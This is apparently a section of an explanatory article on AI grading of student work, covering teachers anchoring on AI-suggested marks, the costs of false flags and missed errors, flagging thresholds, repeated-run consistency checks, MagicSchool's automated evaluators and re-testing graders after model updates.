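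Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the AI label's effect to teachers thinking the AI more competent. This is doubtful, because the same paper reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios. The experiment also involved only one imaginary student per teacher, so it can't show how teachers would behave over a stack of 200 papers. They might rely on the AI more as they tire, or less as they see its mistakes. The same researchers registered a further trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), on whether explanations and other cues help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

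Real grading shows signs of the same pull towards the suggested mark. In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (2026), Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues had experienced graders at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel mark short mathematics tests with and without GPT-5.1's suggested marks. With the suggestions, grading took about 23% less time, and the typical difference between two human graders shrank. The average difference hardly changed, so a few large disagreements remained. The researchers think the suggestions acted as an anchor. Closer agreement does not mean the marks were more accurate, because two graders can accept the same wrong suggestion.

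Teachers could avoid anchoring on the AI's marks by marking the answers themselves first, but they would then lose most of the time the AI saves. A compromise is to do this for a random sample and read the AI's marks first for the rest.

### Who bears the cost

Strong students have more right answers that a grader can falsely flag, while weak students have more errors that it can overlook, so they are more likely to miss help they need. Suppose a grader flags 10% of right answers and misses 30% of wrong ones on a test with 20 one-point questions. On average, a student with 18 right answers would lose 1.8 points to false flags and gain 0.6 from overlooked errors, scoring 16.8. A student with 8 right answers would lose 0.8 and gain 3.6, scoring 10.8. The gap between their scores would shrink from 10 points to 6, and the grader would typically overlook three or four of the weaker student's mistakes.

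That calculation assumes that the grader's two rates are the same for both students. Few studies have measured the actual harm. Li and colleagues expected grading mistakes to hurt weaker students' learning more, but found no evidence of this. In their survey, overlooking errors reduced stronger students' success on the altered problem from 45% to 19%, and weaker students' from 24% to 11%. The drop is larger in percentage points for the stronger students but about the same in proportion. Stronger students were also less likely to notice an overlooked error, perhaps because they were more confident in their answers. About two thirds of the participants expected an A, so the study provides little evidence about students who were really struggling.

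Students who use unusual but valid methods may face more over-reporting. Several studies give examples, such as the Munich student whose loop printed the odd numbers in an unexpected way. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, report that GPT-4o penalised correct but messy or uncommon solutions in their earlier work. None of these studies compares over-reporting rates for common and uncommon methods, so the size of any difference is unknown. A school could measure it by comparing the rate for correct answers that follow the reference solution with the rate for those that don't. If the rates differ, students who learned mathematics in another country or taught themselves might lose more marks than their classmates, though this too is an inference.

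A clearer rubric can remove some of this risk. One rubric at the University of Amsterdam deducted a point unless the student "explicitly" mentioned division by zero, and GPT-4o penalised students who wrote that you cannot divide by 0. AI graders misgraded 45% of the answers to that question with the old wording and 14% with a looser one, although the models had also changed. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues recommend listing acceptable alternative methods in the rubric. They also found that loose wording can lead a model to overlook errors. A rubric that gave 4 points for "factoring correctly" led the model to reward any factorisation, including ones that did not help solve the problem.

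### When to flag an answer

How ready a grader should be to flag an error depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an answer contains an error, given everything the grader can see. If the grader flags the answer, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_false. If it passes the answer, it is wrong with probability p, at a cost of C_miss. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

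(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false flag is three times as harmful as a miss, the grader should flag a suspected error only when the probability that it is real is above 0.75. If a miss is three times as harmful as a false flag, the grader should flag whenever that probability is above 0.25.

There is a good case for the lower figure on homework, because a student who receives a false flag can reread the answer, ask a teacher and lose little, while an overlooked error will probably go unnoticed. A final exam favours the higher figure, because a student can lose a grade or a place on a course over a false flag, and a correct flag teaches little to the many students who never see their paper again. Licensing exams for nurses or electricians are different, because passing someone who lacks the skill can hurt other people.

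The relative cost of false flags and misses can change which grader is better. In the class of 1,000 answers where 20% are faulty, grader A makes 120 false flags and misses 10 errors, while grader B makes 24 false flags and misses 80. If a false flag costs 3 units and a miss costs 1, A's mistakes cost 370 units and B's cost 152. With the costs reversed, A's mistakes cost 150 and B's cost 264. At their current thresholds, B is therefore better for exams, where false flags cost more, and A is better for homework, where misses cost more. But A is better at telling faulty work from sound work. If its threshold were raised until it made only 24 false flags, its mistakes on the exam would cost about 114 units, less than B's.

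If students successfully appeal two thirds of false flags, the average harm from a false flag might fall from 3 units to 1, which would lower the threshold for flagging to 0.5. The remaining harm would fall entirely on students who do not appeal, so a school should know who they are before relying on appeals.

A teacher's review is a third option. If it costs R per answer and always gives the right result, it is worthwhile whenever both p × C_miss and (1 − p) × C_false are greater than R. If a false flag costs 3 units, a miss 1 and a review 0.3, the grader should pass answers with p below 0.3, flag those with p above 0.9, and send the rest to a teacher. The Greek experiment suggests that real reviews are less reliable than assumed here, and therefore worth less.

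All of this requires an accurate value of p. A language model that reports 90% confidence may be right much less often, so a school would have to compare the model's stated probabilities with what teachers find when they check the same answers. If the grader assigns a 75% chance of an error to each answer in a group, teachers should find errors in about three quarters of them.

### Repeated grading and panels

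One way to estimate a grader's uncertainty is to run it several times and check how consistent its scores are. Korthals and colleagues had three small models score the answers of 46 students on a programming course 20 times each. They used the most frequent score as the grade and its share of the 20 runs as the measure of certainty. On four of the five assignments, they used a fixed rule that sent answers with certainty below 70% to a human grader. They simulated this step by substituting marks that people had already given.

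The review improved accuracy and would have saved 40% to 90% of the manual grading time. On the first assignment, which the researchers had used to tune the method, only about 7% of the grades from a single run of GPT-4.1-nano fell within the human graders' range, compared with 61% after repeated runs and review. Review can lower both error rates, since an unstable verdict may be wrong in either direction. However, the reviewed grades still leaned slightly low, by about 1% of the available points. Repetition also can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, because a grader that misreads the rubric the same way in all 20 runs looks completely certain.

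Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They ran GPT-5.1 five times on each answer and looked for a level of disagreement that would reliably separate harmless variation from real errors, but found none. About 3% of the differences between the model and the human graders were larger than any between two people, so the researchers kept a human check on every answer. Five runs give a rougher measure than 20, and a cutoff that saves time on average can still let serious mistakes through. Korthals and colleagues suggest that larger reasoning models such as GPT-5 might need no human review, but they tested this on a single course.

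How the runs are combined determines which kind of mistake becomes rarer. The table shows what would happen if grader A, with an over-reporting rate of 15% and a miss rate of 5%, marked every answer three times and its mistakes were independent.

| Rule for flagging | Over-reporting rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 15% | 5% |
| Any of three runs flags | 38.6% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three flag | 6.1% | 0.7% |
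| All three flag | 0.3% | 14.3% |

Only the majority rule lowers both rates. The Brussels workflow instead suggested the highest of the five marks, to protect students from undeserved deductions. This works much like the rule in the last row, since a deduction counts only if every run makes it. As expected, when the suggested marks fell outside the range of the two human graders' marks, they were mostly too high.

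Real gains are smaller than those in the table because repeated runs make some of the same mistakes. Different models can also make the same mistakes, as Zhao and Li's did on the science answers. But combining three models made doubtful scores easier to identify in the study by Korthals and colleagues.

Teachers who review only flagged answers can correct over-reporting but will never find an overlooked error. In the class where 20% of answers are faulty, most of grader A's mistakes are false flags and most of B's are misses. A teacher using A should therefore spend most of the review time on flagged work, but with B, reading passed work is worthwhile if misses do serious harm. With either grader, the teacher should check some passed work to measure the miss rate, as in the audit described earlier. When a calculation or a program can test the grader's proposed correction, running that test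 first can save the teacher time.

### When real failures are rare

Too many false alarms can make checking useless. In September 2026, the education company MagicSchool reported such a case in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, by Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues. The company's AI tools write lesson plans, answer students' questions and comment on their writing. MagicSchool checks the tools' output with 21 automated evaluators, each for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or unearned praise. The evaluators judge AI output rather than student work, but the same trade-off between false flags and misses applies.

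On 2,482 invented test cases, the evaluators originally raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 (0.6%) were correct. They raised false flags in fewer than 8% of their roughly 52,000 judgements, but real failures were so rare that the false flags still far outnumbered the correct ones.

The company then made three changes. It ran many evaluators up to five times and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. It chose the best model for each evaluator and rewrote rubrics so that a debatable or isolated flaw no longer counted. Flags fell to 88, of which 43 (48.9%) were correct.

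Each of these changes could increase misses, so the company also tested the evaluators on 570 invented cases with severe, obvious failures. The final versions caught all of them, whereas individual evaluators had caught between 73% and 100% before the changes. This result is weak evidence about less obvious failures, which the softer rubrics were designed to let through. Rohlfs and colleagues also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases they used to measure the improvement, so results on new cases may be worse.

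Ordinary student work contains far more errors than MagicSchool's test cases, so a grader's flags will usually be right more often. MagicSchool's results apply more directly to rare errors, such as a misconception that two students in a hundred have, or any error in a very strong class. In these cases, a teacher who checks ten flags and finds no errors may stop reading them, and will then miss the real errors just as if the grader had not flagged them.

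### Re-testing after updates

MagicSchool's experience also shows that a grader's threshold can move suddenly. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the company's factual-accuracy evaluator, the share of outputs that passed fell from 97% to 11% in one day. Staff had to investigate to confirm that the change was in the evaluator rather than the outputs.

A school would notice a change that large without a test. To catch smaller ones, it could keep a fixed set of past answers, both sound and faulty, with labels that several teachers have agreed on. After every update to the model, prompt or rubric, it would rerun the grader on the set and compare both error rates with the old ones. With 200 sound answers, the school could detect a rise in the over-reporting rate from 5% to 10%, but not one much smaller. It would need a similar number of faulty answers to detect a change in the miss rate.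 The school should keep the answers off the internet so that they don't end up in a later model's training data.
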